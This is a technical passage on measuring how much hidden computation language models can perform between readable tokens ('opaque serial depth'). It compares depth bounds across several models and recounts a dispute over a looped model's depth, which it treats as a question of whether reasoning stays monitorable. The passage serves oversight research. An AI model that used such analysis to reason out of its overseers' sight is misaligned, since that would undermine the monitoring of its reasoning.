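Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with stricter rules, so that people can settle the matter before training begins. They call an output *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

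- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating human-understandable material, which can include code and images, or text from another model that meets these conditions.
- Virtually every token the model can choose at that point got its meaning this way, or has a meaning that people assigned to it, such as "end of reply".
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for another network's internal state.

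Training must also not pass gradients from later steps back through the output. Ordinary written reasoning meets this condition because gradients can't pass through the choice of a token.

The *NLS depth* is the longest path between natural-language-rooted outputs. Reasoning that later training has made illegible still counts as readable under these rules, because its tokens began as human language. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that the measure depends only on the design, training recipe and intended use. A low NLS depth limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but is not evidence that anyone can understand the tokens.

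The two versions agree on the clearest cases and disagree on some recent designs.

| Intermediate output | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | Readable | Readable |
| Diffusion drafts made only of tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Weighted mixtures of several tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | Depends on training | Not readable |

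### Bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, treating only input and output tokens as readable. They also wrote a program that calculates bounds from a model's code in seconds. All figures are for the longest context each model supports, about 32,000 tokens for the smallest and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
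|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's bounds are about 28% higher because it follows the code as written and misses ways to combine steps. For instance, it counts adding a constant after a sum as a separate step, although the constant could be included in the sum.

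Calculated by hand, each model's depth is between 170 and 190 units per layer, so depth is roughly proportional to layer count. Context length has little effect on depth. For the smallest model the bound is 4370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40 units. Filler tokens therefore add almost no depth, even when they raise a model's accuracy.

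### How depth grows in other designs

In models that reason without readable tokens, the chain can run from one position to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive growth rates for serial depth in several designs, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and T_cot the number of unreadable reasoning steps. The last column gives each rate's value for 50 layers, a width of 4,096, 4,096 tokens and 1,000 reasoning steps.

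| Design | Growth rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L(log T + log D) | 1,200 |
| Recurrent | (L + T) log D | about 50,000 |
| Continuous thought | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) | 1,200,000 |

In an ordinary model, only a written token carries results back to lower layers, so an opaque path can pass through each layer only once. A recurrent network updates a state at every token, so a path can also take one step per token. With continuous thought, the path passes through every layer once per reasoning step.

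Sheffield and colleagues point out that looping multiplies the depth of the repeated layers by the number of loops. Depth grows much faster if the model shares stored results between loops. A later token's first loop could then read what an earlier token's last loop produced, so the chain would lengthen with every token. Two models with the same loop count could therefore have very different depths, depending on which stored results they can read.

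Unreadable memory that persists between conversations removes the bound on serial depth. If a model can read stored internal states, process them and write them back, the chain of computation behind any stored item can grow for as long as people use the model. An evaluator could get a finite figure by counting the writes, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to give any assurance.

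Running a model one token at a time doesn't always give it high serial depth. Mamba normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but it has an equivalent form in which much of the work happens in parallel. Circuit depth depends on the shallowest equivalent circuit, even if the chips execute a much longer chain of steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give Mamba only a moderately higher depth than an ordinary model.

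### Redwood's formula

Sheffield and colleagues also change the permitted gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and return one 32-bit number, with the network's weights built into the gates as constants. For an ordinary model with L layers, a width of d and a context of S tokens, they get the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Each layer contains four large sums whose size depends on the width, and a fifth over the positions in the text. The 17 includes a shorter sum inside attention, the extra width of the layer's second half, and about eight small operations.

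The rounding comes from adding numbers in pairs. Ten rounds can add 1,024 numbers, but 1,025 numbers need an eleventh. A model of width 1,152 therefore has the same depth as one of width 2,048. For Gemma 3 1B, this rounding in the width terms adds about 4% to the total.

A model with 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and a million-token context has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling the number of layers would double that figure. Doubling the width would add 400, and doubling the context would add 100.

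This formula explains why depth has risen slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that across open models, depth grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a common rule for efficient training, parameters grow as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of compute. If compute continues to rise fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. The greatest depth they found for any open model with written reasoning was at most 17,000.

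For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976. Their detailed calculation gives 1,954. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes that every layer reads the whole context, but 22 of Gemma's 26 layers read only the latest 512 tokens.

### Why the same model scores 4,490 and 1,954

The DeepMind bound for Gemma 3 1B is 2.3 times Redwood's. Both calculations add up the depth of the layers in the same network at the same context length. One of the 22 short-range layers counts as 169 units in DeepMind's calculation and 73 in Redwood's. A step-by-step comparison divides the difference as follows, although the division is approximate where one Redwood gate performs several operations.

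| Part of one layer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 82 | 5 | 77 |
| Turning attention scores into weights | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Matrix multiplications | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| Encoding positions and scaling | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 73 | 96 |

About four-fifths of the gap comes from *normalisation*, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The network squares the numbers, adds the squares, takes a root and multiplies each number by the result. This takes 17 steps for 1,152 numbers, and Gemma does it four times per layer, plus once more on shorter lists inside attention. DeepMind's calculation finishes each normalisation before the next operation begins. Redwood's starts the next matrix multiplication on the unscaled numbers, computes the scaling factor at the same time and applies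 it afterwards. Both methods give the same answer because scaling every number in a sum scales the sum by the same factor.

That rearrangement needs little more than multiplication gates, which DeepMind's rules also permit. The same is true of Redwood's shortcut for attention weights, which divides once at the end instead of dividing every weight first. So most of the gap doesn't come from the definitions. Redwood's more powerful gates explain perhaps a tenth of it, mainly because two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit input, so a gate can combine four numbers at once. Applying Redwood's shortcuts under DeepMind's rules would probably bring the 4,490 most of the way down to 1,954.

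An absolute depth means little without the method used to calculate it. Gemma 3 1B has upper bounds of 5,728, 4,490 and 1,954, depending on the method. If an evaluator sets a budget of 3,000, the lowest bound shows that a forward pass fits within it under Redwood's rules. The other two don't show that it exceeds the budget, because the real depth could be lower than either bound.

The ratio between similar models' depths varies much less with the method of calculation. Gemma 3 27B is 2.60 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B by DeepMind's hand calculation, 2.59 times by its program and 2.70 times by Redwood's formula. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated with the same method and effort. A developer could also do this without revealing its model's architecture.

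Ratios between different designs are less dependable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a 512-token context, while the ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B, had 48 layers and its full context. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same program to Gemma 4 models at a context of 256,000 tokens. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version. This result may reflect how Google wrote the code for the experts as much as the depth the function requires.

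### DiffusionGemma

Google's diffusion model DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the current draft and one list of numbers per position to the next. Each list is an average of the representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position.

A person can read the draft but not the lists. Engels and colleagues therefore calculated the depth under both assumptions and compared it with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on.

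| Assumption about what passes between rounds | Bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The higher figure is a worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

To test whether the lists could count as readable, the researchers limited each one to either the eight most probable tokens at that position or the tokens with a probability above 3%, and removed the information about all the others. Neither limit lowered the model's scores on tests of coding, competition mathematics and science. They then examined the lists produced while the model answered 800 prompts from real users. Under the 3% rule, most of the tokens were the final token for that position, a similar token, or the final token for a nearby position. The top-eight rule included many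 tokens that people couldn't interpret, because once the model is confident of one token, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a hidden channel to perform well on those tests. It is weaker evidence for marking the lists as readable, because the restricted lists still contain exact probabilities, so each is a weighted mixture of tokens rather than text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat such mixtures as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues disagree. They know of the experiments and still class DiffusionGemma as having high depth, partly because they expect this kind of analysis to work less well on larger models.

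So one decision about what counts as readable changes the result by a factor of 26, while the choice of calculation method changed Gemma 3 1B's bound by at most a factor of three. Anyone who states a limit in opaque serial depth therefore needs to publish which outputs they count as readable.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3

Two open models have a high NLS depth for their number of layers, and the reasons differ. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the cause is a small calculation with many steps. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table of numbers until they add up correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs it twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds about 100 units of depth:

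2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200

Each run takes in only 16 numbers, uses no learned parameters, and makes up a negligible share of the model's arithmetic. A chain of rescalings can't carry out a plan or recall a fact. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition.

It is less clear how much of the model's depth comes from this flaw. Sheffield and colleagues write that the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter without these steps, but subtracting 12,200 from a total of at most 17,000 would leave less than 30% of it. Another long path may run alongside the rescaling and become the longest once the rescaling is removed, or they may have meant that the remaining path is 25% as long. The second reading fits better with their formula, which gives a depth of about 5,400 for an ordinary 61-layer model with a width of about 8,000 and a million-token context.

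One remedy would be to allow larger gates. If a gate could take two 256-bit inputs, it could process all 16 numbers at once, and the whole calculation would count as one step. The weights would then have to enter the circuit as inputs, because otherwise small learned parts of the network could also shrink to one gate. This fix would not work for a bigger table. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it. Until there is such a measure, an evaluator can exclude such steps by stating how many numbers they process and that they contain nothing learned.

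Kimi-K3's extra depth is harder to discount. Many of its layers use a form of attention that compresses earlier text into a running state and updates that state at each token. As with Mamba, an equivalent parallel calculation keeps the depth from growing in proportion to the text, but the overhead is larger. The extra steps use learned parameters to process what the model has read, so they could contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider Kimi-K3 somewhat harder to oversee than an ordinary model of its size, though probably easier than one that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. If they are right, equal depth in the two designs doesn't mean equal capacity for hidden reasoning.

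### What a depth limit leaves unlimited

Opaque serial depth, unlike tokens and operations, doesn't add up over a reply. Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of at most 1,954 whether it answers immediately or writes forty tokens of reasoning first, because each token starts a new chain. So under the schema for budget-relative knowledge, a model that names the right element only after a page of readable reasoning would know the answer at the same budget as a model that names it at once.

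An evaluator can tell those cases apart by prohibiting written reasoning and using depth to limit the computation within the permitted passes. Alternatively, the evaluator can count *serial depth*, the length of the whole chain of computation, including the parts that run through readable tokens. Forty passes through Gemma 3 1B would then have a serial depth of up to 78,160 units. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need both quantities because they want systems with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

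In ordinary models, the depth is also nearly the same for every question. A single pass goes through all the layers whether the question asks for the sum of two and two or the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. Lowering the budget below one pass rules such a model out rather than making it answer with less computation. Only designs with a variable number of loops, rounds or hidden steps have a range of depths to test.

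### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

At the start of September 2026, just before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model had a looped design. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared this design to the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn, and said OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

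Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". As quoted in the post, he didn't say whether Astra loops or how many layers or loops it has. The post's estimate of three or four loops is a guess based on his remark.

If Astra ran through its layers dozens of times per token, as Huginn can, its depth would almost certainly be more than twice GPT-4's, which Pachocki's statement rules out. But the statement is hard to turn into a measurement, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture and Pachocki didn't say whether he was counting layers or circuit depth, or at what context length. If he calculated both depths the same way, the ratio would probably hold despite these uncertainties, as it does for Gemma 3, but it might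 not when a looped model is compared with an ordinary one.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also a poor guide to how Astra differs from the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous best models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical rate of growth, even a doubling would take three to four years.

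Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's version, objected that the statement describes a setting, not necessarily a limit. If the number of loops is adjustable, OpenAI could truthfully report a low depth now and raise it later with little or no further training. He asked whether the model could readily run at a much greater depth and whether it would perform better there. Published experiments suggest that the effect of more loops on performance varies between models. Huginn improved up to 32 loops, while the coding models that Yang and colleagues trained got worse beyond two. These results don't establish how a much larger model would behave.

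Experts also disagree about how much depth would be a concern. Geoffrey Irving, who had consulted specialists in circuit complexity, argued that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds, which the post takes to mean hundreds of layers, is a "fake bound". Fabien Roger had proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations avoids readable tokens. He estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, which would allow 250 loops. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so its depth by Redwood's formula is 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or 8,064, and the same threshold would allow only 12 loops. Applying either threshold to Astra requires knowing which operations to count.

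Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's documentation for Astra shows the model's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor but say the cause is unclear. Pachocki acknowledged a negative trend and attributed it to reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

Testing Astra without written reasoning would be informative, but it wouldn't reveal the depth. If a test gave Astra a no-CoT horizon four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, that would be a large jump, since a fourfold rise takes about two years at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. It could still be consistent with Pachocki's statement. The post quotes an estimate from that research that 1.3 times as many layers double the horizon, so about 1.7 times as many would quadruple it. The post also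 warns that the estimate has several confounders, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

Changes that don't affect depth could produce the same fourfold rise. A wider model can store more facts and do more in parallel, and a model with more training may have memorised some of the answers. Developers can also train a model to do in a single pass what it previously wrote out over several steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that this doesn't raise NLS depth, since it adds no layers to the network.

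A useful test would give both models the same questions, prompts and amount of filler, and check that neither reasoned out of sight before answering. Even a well-run comparison of two different models couldn't separate the effect of depth from the effects of size and training. Running Astra with different numbers of loops could isolate the effect of depth, if its design allows it, but only OpenAI can do that. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to publish this kind of evidence as they begin to explore such designs.

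## Whether one budget can be converted into another

If a generated token were always equivalent to the same number of loops or floating-point operations, an evaluator's choice of budget variable would matter about as little as the choice between miles and kilometres.

Within a single ordinary model, one budget can nearly be converted into another. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each token takes about 16 billion FLOP before attention and goes through 32 layers. For a given prompt, anyone who knows how many tokens the model wrote can work out the total FLOP and the number of layer passes. Conversion becomes a problem when the same limit has to apply to a second model.

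### Three systems and one question

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, can all name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, given a 100-token prompt that includes some instructions. The systems are hypothetical, though B has roughly Huginn's proportions.

- A is an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It writes 300 tokens, ending with the answer.
- B is a looped model. A block of four layers with 1.5 billion parameters runs 32 times, and four other layers, also with 1.5 billion parameters, run once. B answers immediately with one token.
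- C is an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters and 120 layers. It also answers immediately with one token.

Suppose too that each system would fail with any less computation, so that the figures below are its thresholds for this question.

| Cost of the answer | A | B | C | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 300 | 1 | 1 | B and C, then A |
| FLOP without the prompt | 4.8 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | B, C, A |
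| FLOP with the prompt | 6.4 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | A, B, C |
| Layers between readable tokens | 32 | 132 | 120 | A, C, B |
| Layers in the whole chain | 9,600 | 132 | 120 | C, B, A |

The FLOP figures assume two operations per parameter per token, count B's repeated block 32 times, and leave out attention.

The order of any two systems in the table depends on the budget variable. With a limit of ten generated tokens, B and C know the answer and A doesn't. With a limit of 8 × 10¹² FLOP including the prompt, only A knows it. With a limit of 125 layers between readable tokens, A and C know it and B doesn't.

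The two FLOP rows rank the systems differently because of the prompt. A does little arithmetic per token but writes 300 tokens, while B and C do a lot of arithmetic on each of the prompt's 100 tokens. A would use as many FLOP as C if the prompt were 25 tokens long, and as many as B if it were about 57. Adding a few sentences of instructions could therefore change which system has the lowest threshold.

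These reversals rule out a fixed conversion rate, and any other rule under which more of one unit always means more of the other, because such a rule would put the systems in the same order in both units. For example, B does half as much arithmetic as C but goes through 12 more layers, so no such rule can convert FLOP into layers.

An evaluator might settle for a conversion that is only roughly right. Computer scientists have long relied on a very rough one.

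### The invariance thesis

The number of steps an algorithm takes depends on the machine that runs it. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, whereas a *random-access machine*, which is closer to a real computer, can go straight to any place in its memory. The *invariance thesis* of Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas, as stated in *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time* (Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab, 2021), holds that all reasonable kinds of machine can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory.

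*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) lists how much the number of steps can increase when one kind of machine simulates another. A two-tape Turing machine can reproduce T steps of a machine with more tapes in about T log T steps, and a one-tape machine can do it in about T². Reproducing T steps of a random-access machine on a Turing machine with several tapes takes at most about T³. Some of the increase is unavoidable. For example, a machine with several tapes can check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards in about n steps, but a one-tape machine needs about n².

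The thesis gives growth rates the neutrality that a budget variable should have. If the number of steps grows as some power of the input's size on one reasonable machine, it grows as some power on all of them, though the power may differ. Theorists accept this loss of detail partly because algorithms call other algorithms. If a procedure takes n² steps and runs another n² procedure at each step, the total is n⁴, so limiting "efficient" to n² would exclude some combinations of efficient procedures.

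The same loss of detail makes the thesis useless for a single model at a fixed budget. Suppose a run takes a million steps on a machine with many tapes. Ignoring constant factors, simulating it takes at most about 20 million steps on two tapes and a trillion on one. Published bounds for the same simulation can also differ. *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) uses a bound of T² for simulating a random-access machine, while Ladha and colleagues give T³, perhaps because they count the steps in operations on large numbers differently. Either bound is good enough for the thesis, but for a run of a million steps they differ by a factor of a million.

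As with perfect play in chess, a limit on growth doesn't constrain a single number. Any two fixed budgets greater than one are polynomially related. For example, a budget of 1,000 forward passes is less than a budget of two raised to the tenth power, which is 1,024.

Growth rates can mislead at practical input sizes. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps with one that takes n^10,000. The exponential algorithm is classed as inefficient, but for an input of size 1,000 it takes about one step, while the polynomial one takes 10^30,000.

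Ladha and colleagues reply that such high powers almost never occur in problems people care about. Once someone finds a polynomial method, others usually improve it. In linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under a set of constraints, the bound on the number of steps fell from about n⁴ to about n^2.38, leaving aside a factor for the length of the numbers. This is a fair defence of polynomial time as a guide to feasibility, but at n = 1,000 that improvement is a factor of about 70,000, and under the thesis the old and new methods count as equivalent.

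Ladha and colleagues also group neural networks with circuits. Each circuit handles inputs of a fixed length, and only an infinite family of circuits has a growth rate. Failing to add 40-bit numbers is not considered a defect in a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers.

Dershowitz and Falkovich prove their version of the thesis only for algorithms that run one step at a time, make no random choices and don't interact with anything. Language models do most of their arithmetic in parallel and usually choose tokens at random. Converting budgets for parallel machines requires tracking how the operations depend on each other as well as how many there are.

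### Work, depth and the number of processors

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. In the definitions of Blelloch and Dhulipala (2018), from their lecture notes *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, the *work* W is the total number of operations and the *depth* D is the longest chain of operations that depend on each other. If each operation takes one unit of time, the time T on P processors satisfies

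max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

The lower limit holds because P processors can't do more than P operations at once, and adding processors can't shorten the longest chain. The upper limit, *Brent's bound*, holds if no processor is idle while an operation is ready to run.

The proof counts two kinds of time step. In some, all P processors are busy, and there can be at most W/P of these before the work runs out. In the others, at least one processor is idle, so every ready operation must be running. Each such step shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there can be at most D of them. The lecture slides *Work & Span*, from Utrecht University, point out that the upper limit is never more than twice the lower one.

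For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions and has a depth of 10. One processor needs 1,023 steps, and unlimited processors need 10. With 64 processors, the formula gives between 16 and 26 steps, and the actual number is 21.

So work and depth convert into time, to within a factor of two, for a fixed number of processors. But which system is faster can depend on that number. Suppose each layer has about 100 sequential operations, close to what Redwood's formula gives for large models. System A then has a depth of 960,000 and C a depth of 12,000. Including the prompt, A's work is 6.4 × 10¹² operations and C's is 2 × 10¹³.

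| Processors | Time for A | Time for C |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 to 65 million steps | at least 200 million steps |
| 1 billion | at least 960,000 steps | 20,000 to 32,000 steps |

With 100,000 processors, A finishes about three times as fast because it has less work to do. With a billion, C finishes at least 30 times as fast because its chain is shorter.

One could turn this into a budget variable by choosing a value of P and limiting W/P + D. P then sets the conversion rate, because one extra step of depth uses as much of the budget as P extra operations. Unlike separate limits on work and depth, this sum ranks all runs. However, the rate is a property of an imagined computer, not of the model, and different values of P give different rankings.

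The result also wouldn't reliably predict running time in seconds. Blelloch and Dhulipala warn that the single-processor model underlying their own ignores differences in how long a real machine takes to fetch data from memory. They recommend using it only to compare growth rates. An ordinary language model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters, so the table probably makes A look faster than it is.

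### What serial steps make possible

We can also compare budgets by what they allow a model to solve. If ten extra layers always helped as much as fifty written tokens, that would be a useful exchange rate, even if the two involved very different arithmetic.

Theorists have studied this question for *transformers*, the networks built from layers of attention that underlie most language models. They ask which problems a transformer with ideal parameters could solve as the input length n grows without limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for transformers that have a fixed number of layers, store each number in a fixed number of bits, and answer without intermediate tokens. These transformers can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, even if their width grows as a power of n.

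AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates, if each gate can take any number of inputs. Fixed depth means that the longest chain of gates doesn't grow with the input. Earlier work considered transformers whose numerical precision grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. These transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, a larger class whose fixed-depth circuits can also use gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

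Written reasoning removes this limit. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of about T gates can solve. The transformer's width only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, the model can write one gate's output per token and use attention to look up the earlier outputs that the next gate needs.

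They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo a fixed number, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and computing the output of a circuit. Theorists believe that these need a chain of steps that grows with the input. The transformers solved them once they had more than a small number of layers if they could write out their reasoning, but otherwise needed a great many layers or failed.

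In this theory, a transformer that writes only about log n tokens stays within the same shallow classes. The number of different texts it could write is polynomial in n. Ten binary tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 texts. A parallel network could therefore check every possible text at once and pick the one that the transformer would have written.

Repeating a block of layers about log n times lets a transformer do much more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can recognise any *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. One such task is tracking which cup hides a ball after a series of swaps. The network combines the effects of neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so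 on, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one round.

The proofs even give specific numbers of layers. For a string of n symbols, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. Thirty-two layers can therefore handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough for *graph connectivity*, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of n points. Each round doubles the length of path the transformer can detect. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 for 2.1 billion.

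The second figure is unreachable in practice, because the method also needs n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. For 2.1 billion points, it would need about 10²⁸ tokens. A context of a million tokens has room for at most 99 points, and 32 layers are already enough for that many. A better method might need less filler, but this one is limited by context length long before it is limited by depth.

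To test the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths and widths to track permutations of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each reached 95% accuracy. According to the line they fitted to the results, a network of width 512 could track about 23 steps with 6 layers, 55 with 12 and 313 with 24. Increasing width helped far less. Doubling the width of the six-layer network to 1,024 raised the fitted length from 23 steps to 30, about as much as adding two layers.

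Doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic per token, while going from six layers to eight adds a third, so the same gain on this task can take very different amounts of FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues found, however, that the balance between depth and width hardly affected average prediction error on ordinary text. The fitted lines come from the best of several training runs and only four widths, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But results on the two measures differ enough to show that the value of a layer depends on the task.

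These theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, not what it would learn in training. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of parameters for all lengths but assume an idealised form of attention. The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't solve connectivity, or track permutations when numbers have log n bits, also depends on unproved conjectures that most theorists accept.

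### Tokens compared with loops

A looped model can gain depth without writing tokens, so the obvious way to convert between loops and tokens would be to find how many tokens one loop can replace. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compare the two by drawing a computation as a graph. Each point is an operation, and arrows lead from it to the operations that use its result. The graph's *size* is its number of points, and its *depth* is the length of its longest path.

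A model that writes its reasoning can work through the graph one operation at a time, so the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the number of operations. A looped model can do all the operations at the same depth in a single loop, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the graph's depth. The number of tokens equivalent to one loop therefore depends on the shape of the graph, and it can differ between two tasks with the same number of operations.

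| Task | Operations | Longest chain | Tokens replaced by one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compose 1,024 permutations, pairing neighbours | 1,023 | 10 | About 100 |
| Square a number 1,023 times, keeping the remainder after each division by a fixed number | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

These figures leave out constant factors and come from particular methods. Composing the permutations from left to right would also take a chain of 1,023 operations. The shorter chain is possible only because neighbouring permutations can be combined in any grouping. For many tasks, nobody knows whether a similar shortcut exists, so even the conversion rate for a single task may be unknown.

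A second paper by the same researchers, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026), extends the result to continuous thought and shows that, with about (log n)^k loops, a looped transformer can solve exactly the problems that majority circuits of depth (log n)^k can solve. With the same number of written tokens, a transformer can solve only problems that such circuits can solve at depth (log n)^(k−1). Loops are therefore strictly more powerful at these counts, provided that deeper majority circuits can solve more problems than shallower ones, which theorists believe but haven't proved.

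The looped model needs more width to gain this advantage. Xu and Sato let the model's width grow with the number of operations, and they compare width to the number of processors in a parallel computer. A model of fixed width couldn't fit all the operations of a large enough graph into one loop. Their 2025 version assumes that the results the looped model has to hold at any one time grow no faster than the input, so the model doesn't need extra space.

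They also acknowledge that counting one loop as equal to one written token may look unfair, since a loop recomputes every position in the text while a written token adds only one. They defend the comparison by arguing that the two take similar amounts of time, because writing a token involves little arithmetic but a lot of waiting for data from memory, while a loop makes better use of the chip. The comparison is thus closer to equal time on current hardware than to equal arithmetic.

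In the permutation task, suppose each permutation takes up one token and the two models have blocks of the same size. The looped model runs 10 loops over 1,024 positions, for 10,240 position updates. The writing model processes 1,024 prompt positions and about 1,023 that it generates, for a total of about 2,047. The looped model needs about a hundredth as many steps as the writing model, but five times as many FLOP.

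Loops don't shorten every computation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a depth of log n, or any fixed power of log n, shouldn't be enough to compute the output of an arbitrary circuit unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. If they are right, a looped model needs many loops for tasks like these, just as an ordinary model needs a long chain of tokens.

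Written reasoning has the advantage on some tasks that involve random choice, such as estimating how many ways there are to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. An exact count can take far too long, but random samples can provide an estimate. If a third of randomly sampled valid colourings make the first region red, the total is about three times the number of valid colourings that do so. One can then fix that region as red and repeat the process on the remaining regions.

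A model that picks its tokens at random can generate such samples one region at a time. Xu and Sato prove that sampled written reasoning can produce reliable estimates for some problems where deterministic latent reasoning can't feasibly produce an exact count. They also show that sampled written reasoning can approximately sample from some probability distributions that deterministic latent reasoning can't. In their 2025 paper, even a weak model can succeed if it samples several answers and takes the most common one.

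This advantage seems to come from the randomness rather than the text. A looped model can also sample its output tokens, and Huginn starts each computation from random numbers, so real looped models aren't limited in the way the theorem assumes. For a budget, the main consequence is that a conversion between sampled tokens and loops is valid only if we also specify where random choices are allowed.

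Zhou and Lu (2026) come closest to a fixed rate in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, where they call the loop count the "exchange rate" between visible reasoning and internal computation. They construct a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine by way of a simpler machine. Each loop performs one step of the simpler machine, and only the state after the last loop becomes a token. A calculation of 12,000 such steps would take 12,000 tokens with one loop per token, but only 4,000 with three.

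In this construction, one loop always replaces one token, whatever the Turing machine is computing, because the transformer follows the machine's steps in order without using parallel shortcuts. The block still runs 12,000 times, and the amount of stored information stays the same up to a constant factor. The threefold saving would therefore count under a limit on tokens but not under a limit on total loops.

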